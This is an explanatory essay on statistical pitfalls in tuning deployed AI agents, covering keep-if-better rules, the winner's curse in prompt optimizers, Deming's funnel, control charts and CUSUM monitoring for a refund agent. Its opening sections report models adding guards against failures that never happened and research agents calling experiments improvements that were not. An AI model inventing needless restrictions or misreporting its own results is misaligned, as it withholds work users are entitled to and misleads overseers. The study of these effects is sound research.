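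Five models each did 12 runs under each condition. When the researchers inserted real violations, the models chose the guard in all 60 runs. When every move was legal and the games had no noticeable pattern, they never chose it. But when a few of the games happened to repeat a square, with every move still marked legal, they chose it in 15 of 60 runs, saying that the repeated moves probably broke a special rule.

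The model added unnecessary guards only when three conditions held together. First, the pattern had to resemble a rule from familiar board games, as repetition does in chess. Three other patterns, such as moves to the corner squares, produced no unnecessary guards in 180 runs. Second, the prompt had to leave open whether there were unstated rules. Adding a sentence saying the rules were complete brought the count to 0 of 60. Third, the prompt had to call the games "failing games". Asking neutrally for whatever guards the games warranted also brought the count to 0 of 60.

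One model, glm-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two of the five models never chose the guard, so the overall rate of 25% is a poor guide to any other model's behavior. Of three models the researchers added later, only one invented the failure, in 2 of its 12 runs. The finding about what happens after a model proposes such a guard is more general.

Many optimizers judge an edit by whether observed failures stop. These games had no failures, so the score was perfect with or without the guard. A loop that accepts any edit that doesn't lower the score will accept the guard, and removing it later can't raise the score. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran such a loop, which could only add guards. The share of runs with the unnecessary guard rose from 1 in 60 after one round to 11 in 60 after four, even though the instructions no longer mentioned failures. A stricter loop, which required the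 score to rise, rejected the guard when it was proposed alone but accepted it in 2 of 60 runs when it was bundled with a useful fix.

Requiring a specific case whose failure the guard demonstrably prevents kept the unnecessary guard out every time, while the two useful fixes always got in. A loop that can also delete guards may do better than one that can only add them, but only if the model removes unnecessary guards even though doing so doesn't change the score.

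The unnecessary guard did no harm in the board game, but a guard in a live agent can block cases the agent would have handled well, and the agent's score may improve as a result. If the refund agent hands a human every dispute that mentions a courier, it will have fewer failures, even if it would have won most of those disputes.

### Agents' verdicts on their own experiments

An agent that revises itself also has to interpret its own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the logs of 119 runs in which agents did open-ended research, and compared the agents' verdicts on their experiments with the logged results, where there were any. In a contest to train a small language model faster, only 16% of the experiments that agents called improvements had beaten the best result so far. In chip design the figure was 29%, slightly lower than the 31% for experiments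 on which the agents gave no verdict.

Under this strict standard, a version that improved on its immediate predecessor but not on the run's best counts as a false claim. In the training contest, though, the researchers could identify noise as a cause, because rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most edits did. Of the 324 follow-up experiments in that contest, 194 (60%) built on an improvement that wasn't real, so chance partly determined what the agents tried next. Measured rates of false acceptance in tuning loops vary with the acceptance rule.

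### Exploring and confirming on different data

A developer could object that this caution would prevent good ideas, since most useful revisions come from reading failures and following hunches, which nobody can specify in advance. Gelman and Loken write that their own most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time, and they don't want "demands of statistical purity to strait-jacket our science". The agent logs also support the objection. Shi and colleagues found that on 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. In chip design, the fourth and later attempts at an idea made up 36% of experiments but contributed only 10% of the real gain. These are correlations, and better agents may simply have more ideas, but the results suggest that a developer should keep trying new things.

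Under the rule against double use, a developer can still read every April transcript, split the data in any way and write a revision for any reason, as long as the evidence for keeping the revision comes from other outcomes. Simmons and colleagues recommend following exploratory work with an exact replication, which uses the same design and analysis. A looser replication lets the researcher choose a new measure or drop a different group, which brings back the original problem. Before May's outcomes arrive, the refund company should therefore write down which failures count, which cases it will exclude, which dates and metric it will use, and which disputes the revision should affect.

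A few new cases may be enough to refute a large apparent effect. The useless edit seemed to win 7 of 7 disputes over damaged goods in April. If there are seven more in May, the chance of winning them all again is 0.6⁷, or about 3%. Gelman and Loken describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perception, then repeated the experiment before publishing. The repeat had a better than 99% chance of reaching significance if the first estimate was right, but it gave p = 0.59.

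Testing on new outcomes removes the bias from choosing after the fact, but 20 outcomes are still too few to show a small gain. If the revision does badly in May and the developer rewrites it after reading May's failures, testing the rewritten version will take outcomes from June or later, because the developer used May's to write it.

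## How often keep-if-better tuning keeps useless changes

The usual way to decide whether to keep a candidate is the keep-if-better rule, which accepts it whenever its measured score exceeds the incumbent's. Researchers often call this greedy acceptance, and many automatic optimizers use it. A false acceptance is a revision that the rule keeps even though it doesn't improve the agent's true performance. With 20 new outcomes for each version, the rule keeps a revision that has no effect about 44% of the time.

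### The chance that a useless edit wins

Suppose the refund company makes an edit that changes nothing, so both versions have a true rate of 60%. The probability that a version wins exactly k of its 20 cases is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 20. The two versions tie with probability P(0)² + P(1)² + … + P(20)², which comes to 12.8%. Neither version has an advantage, so each comes out ahead in half of the remaining 87.2%. The company therefore keeps the useless edit 43.6% of the time.

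The probabilities of all the score pairs in which the candidate leads by at least four wins add up to 12.9%, so about one useless edit in eight appears to raise the success rate by 20 points or more. The useless edits that the company keeps appear to raise it by 14 points on average. When you choose a version for its high score, that score is probably too high, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

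Collecting more outcomes doesn't lower the 44% rate. With 80 outcomes per version, it rises to 47% because ties become rarer. The apparent gains shrink, though, and a useless edit leads by 20 points or more in less than 1% of comparisons. Running both versions on the same cases helps a little. If their outcomes differ on 15% of cases, a useless edit wins about 38% of comparisons over 20 cases.

The rule does favor good edits, but only weakly.

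| True effect of the edit | Chance of acceptance, 20 new outcomes per version |
|---|---|
| 10 points worse | 21% |
| 5 points worse | 32% |
| None | 44% |
| 5 points better | 56% |
| 10 points better | 69% |

The share of accepted edits that are useless depends on the mix of edits the developer proposes. If half of the proposed edits raise the rate by ten points and the rest do nothing, 39% of the accepted ones are useless. If only one in ten raises the rate and the rest do nothing, 85% of the accepted ones are useless. If one in ten raises the rate by ten points, three in ten lower it by ten points, and the rest do nothing, the gains and losses among the accepted edits nearly cancel.

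### Comparing with an old score

The calculation assumes that the company collects 20 new outcomes for the incumbent for every comparison. That takes an extra month each time, so a developer will often compare the candidate with the incumbent's existing score. The chance of keeping a useless edit then depends on how lucky that score was.

| Incumbent's score on record | Chance that a useless edit beats it |
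|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 94% |
| 10 of 20 | 76% |
| 12 of 20 | 42% |
| 14 of 20 | 13% |
| 16 of 20 | 2% |

The top row describes a developer who revises the agent after a bad month and then compares the next month with the bad one. Almost any edit will look like an improvement in that comparison.

Over a longer period, lucky scores make later edits harder to accept, including real improvements. Suppose the company runs the original agent for one month, then tries a useless edit in each of the next 11, always comparing it with the score the current version got in its first month. Each lucky score that sets a new record raises the score that later edits have to beat, so the company keeps only 1.6 of the 11 edits on average. But by the end of the year, the current version's recorded score averages 77%, while its true rate is 60%. An edit with a true rate of 70% would beat a new measurement of the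 current version 69% of the time, but it beats a recorded score of 15 out of 20 only 24% of the time and a recorded 16 out of 20 only 11% of the time.

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) call this "ratchet slippage" in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*. They had a model repeatedly edit the scaffold of a travel-planning agent and scored each version on 48 tasks. In an early series of edits, one lucky score became the reference, and the loop then rejected eight candidates in a row whose scores differed from it by no more than noise. Some of those eight may also have been useless, but the loop had no way to test this. In a series with another model, four accepted edits together made the agent worse.

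Tian and colleagues then began remeasuring each accepted scaffold with four new runs and using the new score as the reference. Three scaffolds scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the loop accepted them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when remeasured. Remeasuring avoids a reference score inflated by luck, but each time it requires another month of the refund company's outcomes. It also raises the chance of accepting a useless edit back to 44%, because the inflated score had been blocking useless edits as well as good ones.

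Some edits this loop accepted could not have had any effect. One referred to a file that didn't exist, and three more in a series on web browsing never ran either. Tian and colleagues now require evidence that an edit's code ran at least once before they judge its score. A developer can make the same check in a few minutes without collecting any outcomes.

### Tuning when there is little to gain

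*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested what the keep-if-better rule does when no large improvement is available. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) that solved grade-school arithmetic problems. In each round, a separate model proposed one change to the prompt, and the loop kept the new prompt if it scored higher on a fixed set of 40 problems. The agents' answers were partly random, as they usually are in deployment. ZayxShawn checked every accepted edit on 120 problems that were not used in the decision.

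| Size of model | Edits accepted per run | Share that were false | Change in accuracy on the other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 points |

The pattern was similar on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions, where the rule accepted 12 to 16 edits per run and 67% to 93% of them were false.

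These percentages are rough. An edit counts as false if accuracy on the 120 problems stayed the same or fell, so the figures include harmless edits. For example, all of the largest model's accepted edits counted as false, yet its accuracy didn't change. An audit of 120 problems can also miss a real gain of a point or two. Each row averages only three runs, and the 3.1-point loss varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 7 points) that it could easily be chance. The number of accepted edits is firmer evidence. The loop rewrote its prompt more than a dozen times per run with no measured gain in accuracy.

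In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted one large improvement by starting the agents with a harmful instruction that the loop could delete. Over five runs for each of two models, keep-if-better accepted about three edits per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. The false share was no lower with 80 test problems than with 20, which agrees with the calculation for useless edits. A stricter rule, which treats each discordant pair as a bet and accepts a candidate only after large winnings, accepted the planted improvement in every run and no other edits. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it gained 74 points in accuracy, against an average of 54 for keep-if-better, though the difference was within the variation between runs. The stricter rule can lose part of a less obvious gain. When the planted improvement was worth about 18 points, it gained 14, while keep-if-better gained all 18.

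### Most later rewrites do harm

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied the same kind of loop in more detail. In each round, a model read its current instruction and four failures, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on a set of items called the selection set, and replaced the current instruction with the best new version if that version scored higher. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K). In some runs, Hu and Tang also scored every new version on 600 other items to estimate its true effect.

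The starting instruction was a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." The first rewrites often improved on it; on TREC, 75% to 100% did. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the version they would replace, depending on the model and task, and the average effect was a loss of 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger or newer model to write them made little difference. Tuning a deployed agent that already works is probably more like the later rounds than the first.

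When the loop chooses the best of several candidates, the winner's curse gets worse, and Hu and Tang calculate by how much. Suppose the true effects of K candidates have a standard deviation of s, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of e. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e²). The best-scoring candidate leads the average candidate by κσ, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (about 1.03 for four candidates). Only the fraction h² = s²/σ² of that lead is real, so the score overstates the best candidate by

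(1 − h²) × κσ.

If the refund company tries four edits on 20 cases each, the standard error of each edit's measured success rate (e) is about 11 points. If the edits' true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured rates have a standard deviation (σ) of about 12 points, and true differences account for 17% of their variance (h² = 0.17). The winner should lead the average edit by about 12 points, on average, but only about 2 of those points reflect a true difference.

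The formula fitted the experiments well on average. Hu and Tang tested its predictions of how much of the winner's lead was real across nine combinations of model and task. The average error was 0.06, or 0.03 with a version that allowed for a few disastrous rewrites. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the lead was real. The formula describes the best candidate before the loop decides whether to accept it. When most candidates are harmful, accepting only those that beat the incumbent adds to the bias, because a harmful edit can pass only if its measured score is much too high.

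### Reported gains and real gains

Hu and Tang then wrote down their hypotheses and ran a larger experiment, with eight runs for each condition. After 20 rounds with a selection set of 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on the 600 other items. With a selection set of 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the score on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

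Larger selection sets also produced better instructions on TREC. When the set grew from 16 items to 256, the gain rose from 13.7 points to 24.2 for the smaller of two models and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger. On arithmetic, no version of the loop gained more than about 3 points, and the size of the set made no clear difference.

The same problem appears with a newer model, with instructions that are already good, and with two widely used prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA rewrites a prompt after reading failures, and MIPROv2 writes a pool of prompts at the start and searches among them. The table compares the percentage-point gain on the selection set with the gain on the 600 other items.

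| Search | Task | 16 items: reported | 16 items: real | 256 items: reported | 256 items: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better, from a good instruction | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Keep-if-better, from a good instruction | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, from one sentence | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, from one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
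| GEPA, from its own best prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, from its own best prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2 | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2 | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The rows that start from a good prompt are the most relevant to a deployed agent. With 16 items, the reported gains were 12 to 25 points, while the real gains were −1.5 to 4 points.

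GEPA found equally good prompts with either size of set, even though the scores it reported were much less accurate with 16 items. Scoring a prompt on 16 items takes fewer test calls, so GEPA could try about ten times as many prompts with the same number of calls. A small selection set may therefore be reasonable for searching, as long as nobody uses its score to judge the result. The refund company can't benefit in the same way, because trying more edits doesn't give it more than 20 outcomes a month.

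The tasks in this study were short, and the edits changed only instructions. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on whole scaffolds, including code and tools, for agents that did research, answered questions about documents and worked at a command line. The models chose between versions using scores on validation cases and had no access to the test cases. In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score (71%), the final version's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. If there were no bias and the two sets of cases were equally hard, this should happen in about half of runs. Ursekar and colleagues point out that the test cases may have been harder, so the 71% can't be attributed to selection alone.

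Their results also show that gains shrink sharply when the starting scaffold is better. On GAIA, the optimizers closed 31% of the gap to a perfect score when they started from a scaffold that didn't work at all, but only 2% when they started from one that scored 0.596. The pattern was almost the same on terminal tasks. If real gains become this small, a larger share of accepted edits will be useless or harmful.

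### Stricter rules over a whole run

ZayxShawn's results suggest demanding stronger evidence before accepting an edit. Hu and Tang tested three ways to do this. The first, an exact test, accepted a candidate only if it won so many of the discordant pairs that a candidate no better than the current version would win as many at most 5% of the time. The second chose the best candidate on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used earlier runs on the same task to estimate how large a measured gain had to be before it was probably real. The table gives the true gains after 20 rounds with 16 items, in percentage points.

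| Rule | TREC, small model | TREC, larger model | Banking77 | GSM8K | Edits accepted in 32 runs | Harmful edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 69 | 19 |
| Exact test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3 | 0 |
| Choose, then confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 | 31 | 5 |
| Calibrated threshold | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 | 50 | 15 |

The exact test accepted no harmful edits, but it accepted almost no others either. With 16 items, a candidate needs a record such as five wins and no losses, or seven wins and one loss, on the discordant pairs, which most real improvements can't achieve. On TREC, the test missed most of the available gain. The other two rules ended about 2 points below keep-if-better on average. Those differences could be chance, but neither rule showed any sign of an overall advantage.

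This limits what we can conclude from ZayxShawn's experiments. The agents in those experiments had either one very large improvement to find or almost nothing to gain, and a strict rule does well in both situations. TREC offered several moderate improvements, and a rule that rejects noise also rejects many of them. False acceptances also did less damage there. Hu and Tang saw losses like ZayxShawn's in their early runs, but not in the eight new runs they did to check.

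Keep-if-better may also have been stricter in their experiment than it sounds. The loop scored each instruction once and reused the result, so an incumbent with a lucky score was hard to replace, as in the refund company's year of useless edits. Keep-if-better accepted only about two edits per run with 16 items, compared with 13 to 21 in ZayxShawn's experiment, where randomness in the agents' answers probably gave later edits new chances to win. In a separate set of runs, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that were better on the 600 other items fell only to 16%. Most of those late improvements were too small to distinguish from zero, though, so it isn't clear that the loop lost much by rejecting them.

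Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report the opposite result for stricter rules. They tuned longer documents that tell an agent how to do a job and use its tools. Their rule accepts an edit only if its wins on discordant pairs are statistically reliable and it breaks few of the cases the incumbent already solves. For example, eight wins and no losses can pass, but five wins and three losses can't. Across five benchmarks and four models, the rule gave a higher final score than keep-if-better in all 20 combinations. On one mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 34 to 49.

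That is strong evidence that stricter rules can help. The results may differ because Wang, Xia and colleagues tuned their rule's strictness on separate data, while the exact test that did so badly on TREC used a fixed 5% level. An edit to a long document may also be more likely to break something that works, which would make blocking harmful edits more valuable. Neither explanation has been tested directly, so a developer can't assume that a stricter rule will help on a new task.

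Checking each edit strictly doesn't guarantee a good result over many edits. *HarnessX* (2026) describes an optimizer that rejected any edit that broke even one task the agent had solved before. Five similar edits in a row passed this check, and the sixth caused a 14% drop. The earlier edits had interacted in ways too small for the check to detect.

### From test sets to live outcomes

Most of these loops use the same test items in every round. A live agent gets new cases each month, so the score to beat stays high only if the developer keeps using the incumbent's old score. If the developer measures both versions again on the new cases, each useless edit again has a 44% chance of being kept.

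Two of Hu and Tang's results come closer to this situation. They replayed single decisions, drawing 16 new items for each. Keep-if-better, choosing the best of four mostly harmful candidates, accepted one in 44% of decisions. (The refund agent's figure is also 44%, but the setups differ and the match is a coincidence.) Of the accepted candidates, 58% were harmful, and the average decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. A calibrated threshold and a calibrated test accepted candidates in only 6% to 8% of decisions and avoided this loss, although about half of the candidates they accepted were still harmful.

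The other result comes from complete runs on TREC in which the loop drew 64 new items every round. Over three runs, it accepted 33 edits, compared with 16 in runs that reused their items. A larger share of the edits were harmful (39% instead of 25%), and the final gain was smaller (14.4 points instead of 21.3). Three runs on one task don't prove much, but both results suggest that stricter rules may be more useful for live outcomes than they were on a reused set.

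Live comparisons are also noisier than these experiments because they are usually unpaired. But a person who tries one edit a month makes far fewer choices than a loop that tests 80 candidates in 20 rounds, so the winner's curse has less chance to build up. People may also write better edits than small models do, which would lower the share of accepted edits that are useless but wouldn't change the 44%.

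There seems to be no published count of how often human developers keep useless changes after watching live outcomes. Getting one would require a record of every edit and a later test of each on enough new cases to measure its effect, which few teams have. The closest evidence comes from interviews. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) quotes one developer as saying, "For two months, all I did was tweak and tune prompts". The developer said accuracy went up, but the team eventually had to settle for what it had. The interviews don't show how much of that rise was real. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of production agents rely mainly on people to evaluate them, so many teams may not apply a numerical rule. A developer who keeps an edit because the latest transcripts look better could do better or worse than 44%, depending on how well they recognize a lucky month.

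## When a bad result calls for a change

Before a keep-if-better rule can apply, the developer has to decide whether the latest results call for a revision. If nothing is wrong with the agent beyond its usual failures, a revision made in response to a bad month is probably useless, and the company has a good chance of keeping it anyway.

### Ordinary variation and specific causes

In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs divided the variation in a factory's output into two kinds. Ordinary variation comes from many small influences that are always present. The rest has a specific cause, such as a broken tool or a bad batch of material. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who popularized Shewhart's ideas, called the two sources common causes and special causes.

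Shraim (2018), in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, describes two mistakes that Shewhart wanted to limit. The first is treating ordinary variation as the result of a specific cause, which Deming called tampering. The second is treating the result of a specific cause as ordinary variation. A team that reacts more readily makes the first mistake more often and the second less often.

The refund agent may win 9 disputes one month and 14 the next through ordinary variation alone. But if the payment system starts writing dates in a new format and the agent then rejects every claim from abroad, those failures have a specific cause that the developer should find and fix. Failures from ordinary variation can also be worth reducing, since an agent that loses 8 disputes in 20 may not be good enough. The latest month's failures are no more informative than any other month's, though, so the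 developer should read several months of them together.

### Deming's funnel

Deming used a simple experiment to show the harm that tampering does. Someone drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a target, and each marble rolls a short way in a random direction before it stops. After each drop, the person may move the funnel, following one of four rules. Pyzdek's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* lists the rules from Deming's 1986 book and the result of each.

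| Rule | What the person does after each drop | Where the marbles land |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves the funnel alone | In a stable scatter around the target, with the smallest variance |
| 2 | Moves the funnel from its present position by the last error, in the opposite direction | In a stable scatter with twice the variance |
| 3 | Measures from the target, and places the funnel as far to the other side as the last marble missed | In wider and wider swings from side to side |
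| 4 | Places the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped | Farther and farther from the target |

Rule 2 fails because it doubles the variance of where the marbles stop after the first drop. Suppose the random rolls e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on each have variance σ². The first marble stops at e₁, so the person moves the funnel to −e₁. The second marble stops at e₂ − e₁. The person then moves the funnel by the opposite of that error, from −e₁ to −e₂, so the third marble stops at e₃ − e₂. Every later marble also combines its own roll with the reverse of the previous one. The two rolls are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ². Under rules 3 and 4, every earlier roll stays in the sum, so the variance after k drops is kσ².

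Suppose the refund agent settles disputes itself when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to staff. Each point on the threshold adds about a point to the success rate, and the company is aiming for 60% because a higher threshold would give staff too much work. After an unlucky month at 45%, the developer raises the threshold by 15 points. The true rate was already 60%, so it is now 75%. The next month's result will probably be above 60%, and the developer will lower the threshold again. Adjusting the threshold this way follows rule 2, and it increases the standard deviation of the monthly rate from 11 points to about 15.

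Raising the threshold by a point after every miss, and never lowering it, is worse. The first month's eight misses raise it from 70% to 78%, and later misses keep raising it until the agent settles hardly any disputes. Its success rate improves meanwhile, but the company can't tell what it has lost, because the disputes the agent no longer handles produce no outcomes to measure.

Shraim had three student volunteers fire balls from a toy catapult. When they left the settings alone, the range of ordinary variation was 11.1 inches wide. When they adjusted the catapult to hit a target at 80 inches, it was 28.1 inches wide. That is much worse than rule 2 predicts, perhaps because the students could change several settings without knowing exactly what each one did. Someone rewriting a prompt can do the same. The students then held the catapult steady and released it the same way each time, and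 the range fell to 8.9 inches. This was one small team, and practice may explain part of the last improvement.

Adjustment can improve a real process because its average may drift, whereas Deming's funnel stays where it is unless someone moves it. Macgregor (1990) pointed out in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that continuous process industries, such as chemicals, have adjusted their processes toward a target for decades with excellent results. If the refund agent's true rate drifted at random by about 2 points a month, the best policy would be to correct about a sixth of each month's gap from 60%. A developer can make such a partial correction only through a setting with a known, gradual effect, such as a threshold, and not by rewriting the prompt.

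### A control chart for 20 outcomes a month

Shewhart's control chart is a plot of results over time with limits that ordinary variation seldom crosses. The usual limits lie three standard errors on either side of the long-run average. For the refund agent they are

0.60 ± 3 × √(0.6 × 0.4/20) = 0.60 ± 0.33,

or about 27% to 93%. A month with 5 wins or fewer, or with 19 or more, is a signal to look for a specific cause. A month at 35% (7 wins) isn't. An unchanged agent will have a month that bad or worse about once every four years, but the company has no good reason to rewrite the prompt when one arrives.

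Minitab's *Attribute Control Charts* gives the false alarm rate of three-standard-error limits as 0.27% per point. The exact rate for the refund agent is 0.21%, or about one false alarm every 39 years. The approximation is worse for agents that seldom fail. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would fall below its lower limit in 1.6% of months, about six times Minitab's figure. SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for p and np Control Charts* therefore provides a table of exact limits for samples of 5 to 50.

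The long-run average has to come from past months that the developer didn't pick for being good or bad. The limits also assume independent cases. If the month's 20 disputes come from five faulty shipments, as in the earlier example, the lower limit falls to 8%.

These limits give few false alarms but are slow to detect a real drop. If the agent's true rate fell to 40%, each month's result would have only a 13% chance of falling below the lower limit, so the company would wait eight months on average for a signal. Minitab adds a second test that detects smaller shifts by checking for nine points in a row on the same side of the average. With one point a month, that takes at least nine months.

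### A cumulative-sum chart for slow declines

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small lasting declines sooner because it adds up evidence from one case to the next. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, describe the version for outcomes that either succeed or fail. The chart starts at zero, and after each case t its new value is

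C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + W_t).

The weight W_t depends on two failure rates, the normal one (c₀) and the lowest one the team would consider unacceptable (c_A). A failure adds log(c_A/c₀) to the running total. A success adds log((1 − c_A)/(1 − c₀)), which is negative. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of successes doesn't make it so low that it hides a later decline.

Suppose the refund company wants to detect a fall in the success rate from 60% to 40%. Then c₀ = 0.4 and c_A = 0.6, and the two weights are equal in size: +0.405 for a failure and −0.405 for a success. The company can therefore keep a running total, adding 1 for each failure and subtracting 1 for each success, but never letting the total fall below zero. If it sets the limit at 10, an alarm means that failures have outnumbered successes by ten since some earlier date. The table gives the average wait for an alarm.

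| True success rate | Monthly chart, signal at 5 wins or fewer | Monthly chart, signal at 7 wins or fewer | CUSUM with a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (false alarm) | 620 months | 48 months | 40 months |
| 50% | 48 months | 8 months | 5.5 months |
| 40% | 8 months | 2.4 months | 2 months |

Most of the CUSUM's apparent advantage over the standard chart comes from allowing more false alarms, as the middle column shows. With its limit raised to 11, the CUSUM gives one false alarm in about 61 months and still detects a fall to 50% in 6.6 months. That is slightly better than the looser monthly chart on both measures.

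A hospital study shows the same trade-off. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, monitored how often newborn babies scored low on a standard health check. For first-time mothers, their chart would give a false alarm every 1,730 deliveries on average and take 710 deliveries to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score. Raising the chart's alarm limit by half increased these figures to 4,420 and 1,300 deliveries.

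The average wait before a false alarm can mislead, because false alarms don't come at regular intervals. The refund company's chart has an average wait of 40 months, but about a one in four chance of a false alarm within the first year. Hubig and colleagues recommend using simulation to choose a limit that gives an acceptable probability of a false alarm over a fixed period. They also found that most charts for hospitals with very few patients gave no alarm within the period even when care had worsened.

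For a forecasting agent, a low success rate may only mean that the questions were hard. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) uses a CUSUM chart to check whether events happen as often as forecast. To detect events that have twice the odds the agent gives them, the chart compares each forecast p with g = 2p/(1 + p), the probability at doubled odds. It adds log(g/p) when the event happens and log((1 − g)/(1 − p)) when it doesn't. In simulations with one outcome at a time, a chart of this kind gave a false alarm every 234 outcomes on average and detected doubled odds after 37. At 20 resolved forecasts a month, that would mean about one false alarm a year and a delay of about two months, plus the time the forecasts take to resolve.

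### Rare and severe failures

Both charts are nearly useless for failures that happen once a year. Suppose the refund agent has never paid a refund to the wrong person in n cases. To find the highest true rate that fits this record, Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set the chance of n clean cases to 5% and solve for the rate p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

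For 20 cases, p is 13.9%, so after a month without any wrong payments, the true rate could still be about one in seven. A shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the limit at 3/n, which is 15% here. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, restrict the shortcut to samples of at least 30, though the error at 20 is small. Bland's stricter convention, in *Detecting a single event*, gives a limit of 17%.

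One failure in 20 is just as uninformative. The exact method that Scholz (2007) sets out gives a 95% interval from 0.1% to 25%.

A month without failures after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked. If a severe failure happens in 1% of cases, 82% of months will pass without one even if nothing is fixed. By Bland's method, the company would need 229 cases, almost a year's worth, for a 90% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, or 15 months.

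Quigley and colleagues give the example of a hospital that changed its policy after a serious incident with a feeding tube. It had an estimated two complications in 500 insertions before the change and none in 125 afterward. By the rule of three, the new rate could be as high as 2.4%, six times the old estimate of 0.4%. They propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate after zero events in n trials. This gives 0.32%, which they read as a sign that the new policy reduced the risk. That seems too generous, because at the old rate the hospital would have had no complications in 125 insertions 61% of the time.

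A developer can often learn more from investigating one failure than from counting outcomes, so a company doesn't have to let a serious failure happen several more times before adding a gate. Suppose the agent refunds $40,000 instead of $400.00 because it misreads a decimal comma. The customer's reaction happens only once, but the developer can rerun the agent on the same recorded documents, with payments switched off, and see what amount it chooses. If it makes the same mistake in five attempts out of five, its failure rate on that case is above 50% with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/5) = 0.55). The developer then has a specific cause and no reason to wait before adding a rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order, which would block the mistake without blocking any proper refund.

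Many gates also block good cases, so whether to add one depends on costs. Suppose a gate would send three disputes a month to staff, at $20 each, and the failure it prevents would cost $5,000. The gate pays for itself if that failure would otherwise happen more than once in seven years, so a single failure in the past year is reason enough to add it. If the failure cost only $100, it would have to happen about every seven weeks to justify the gate, and the company can check that by counting past failures.

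The failure must also be real, since models sometimes propose guards against failures that never happened. And a gate can itself do harm. AllPath, the self-revising trading agent, limits the value of orders but exempts those that close an option position. Zhang and Li explain that closing reduces risk, so a gate that could trap the operator in a position would be dangerous.

They also describe faults in the live system. A single instance was enough to establish each one, without statistics, because anyone could trace it in the records. At one point the broker's system returned a success code for orders but no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and used up five one-time trading rules on trades that didn't exist. The software now treats a missing order number as an error. In another case, all four live strategies remained in draft status for days, so nothing was monitoring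 their stop-losses (orders to sell if the price falls too far). The display now marks every unmonitored strategy.

### Changed conditions or bad luck

When a chart gives an alarm, the cause may be in the data. Sibanda and Sibanda advise checking that the records are accurate before investigating anything else. For the refund company, that might mean checking whether a change in the appeals process has altered which disputes count as lost.

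The next step is to list what changed and when. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists users' requests, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and refusal rules as possible sources of drift in a deployed system. Franck and colleagues suggest asking whether someone updated the model without checking it again, whether conditions such as the season differ, and whether new kinds of cases have appeared. A dated list that the team updates with each change is better than one written after a bad month, because people looking for an explanation will usually find a change that fits.

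Measures other than final outcomes can often settle the question sooner. The refund agent might make 100 tool calls a month, of which one usually fails. If ten fail this month, a tool has almost certainly changed, even if the agent won its usual 12 disputes. The company can also rerun the unchanged agent every month on the same few dozen recorded disputes. If its decisions change more than they normally do between runs, the model or a tool has probably changed. If they stay the same while live results get worse, the customers or products are more likely to have changed. A trading firm can compare its agent with a simple fixed strategy over the same days, since a loss they share probably came from the market.

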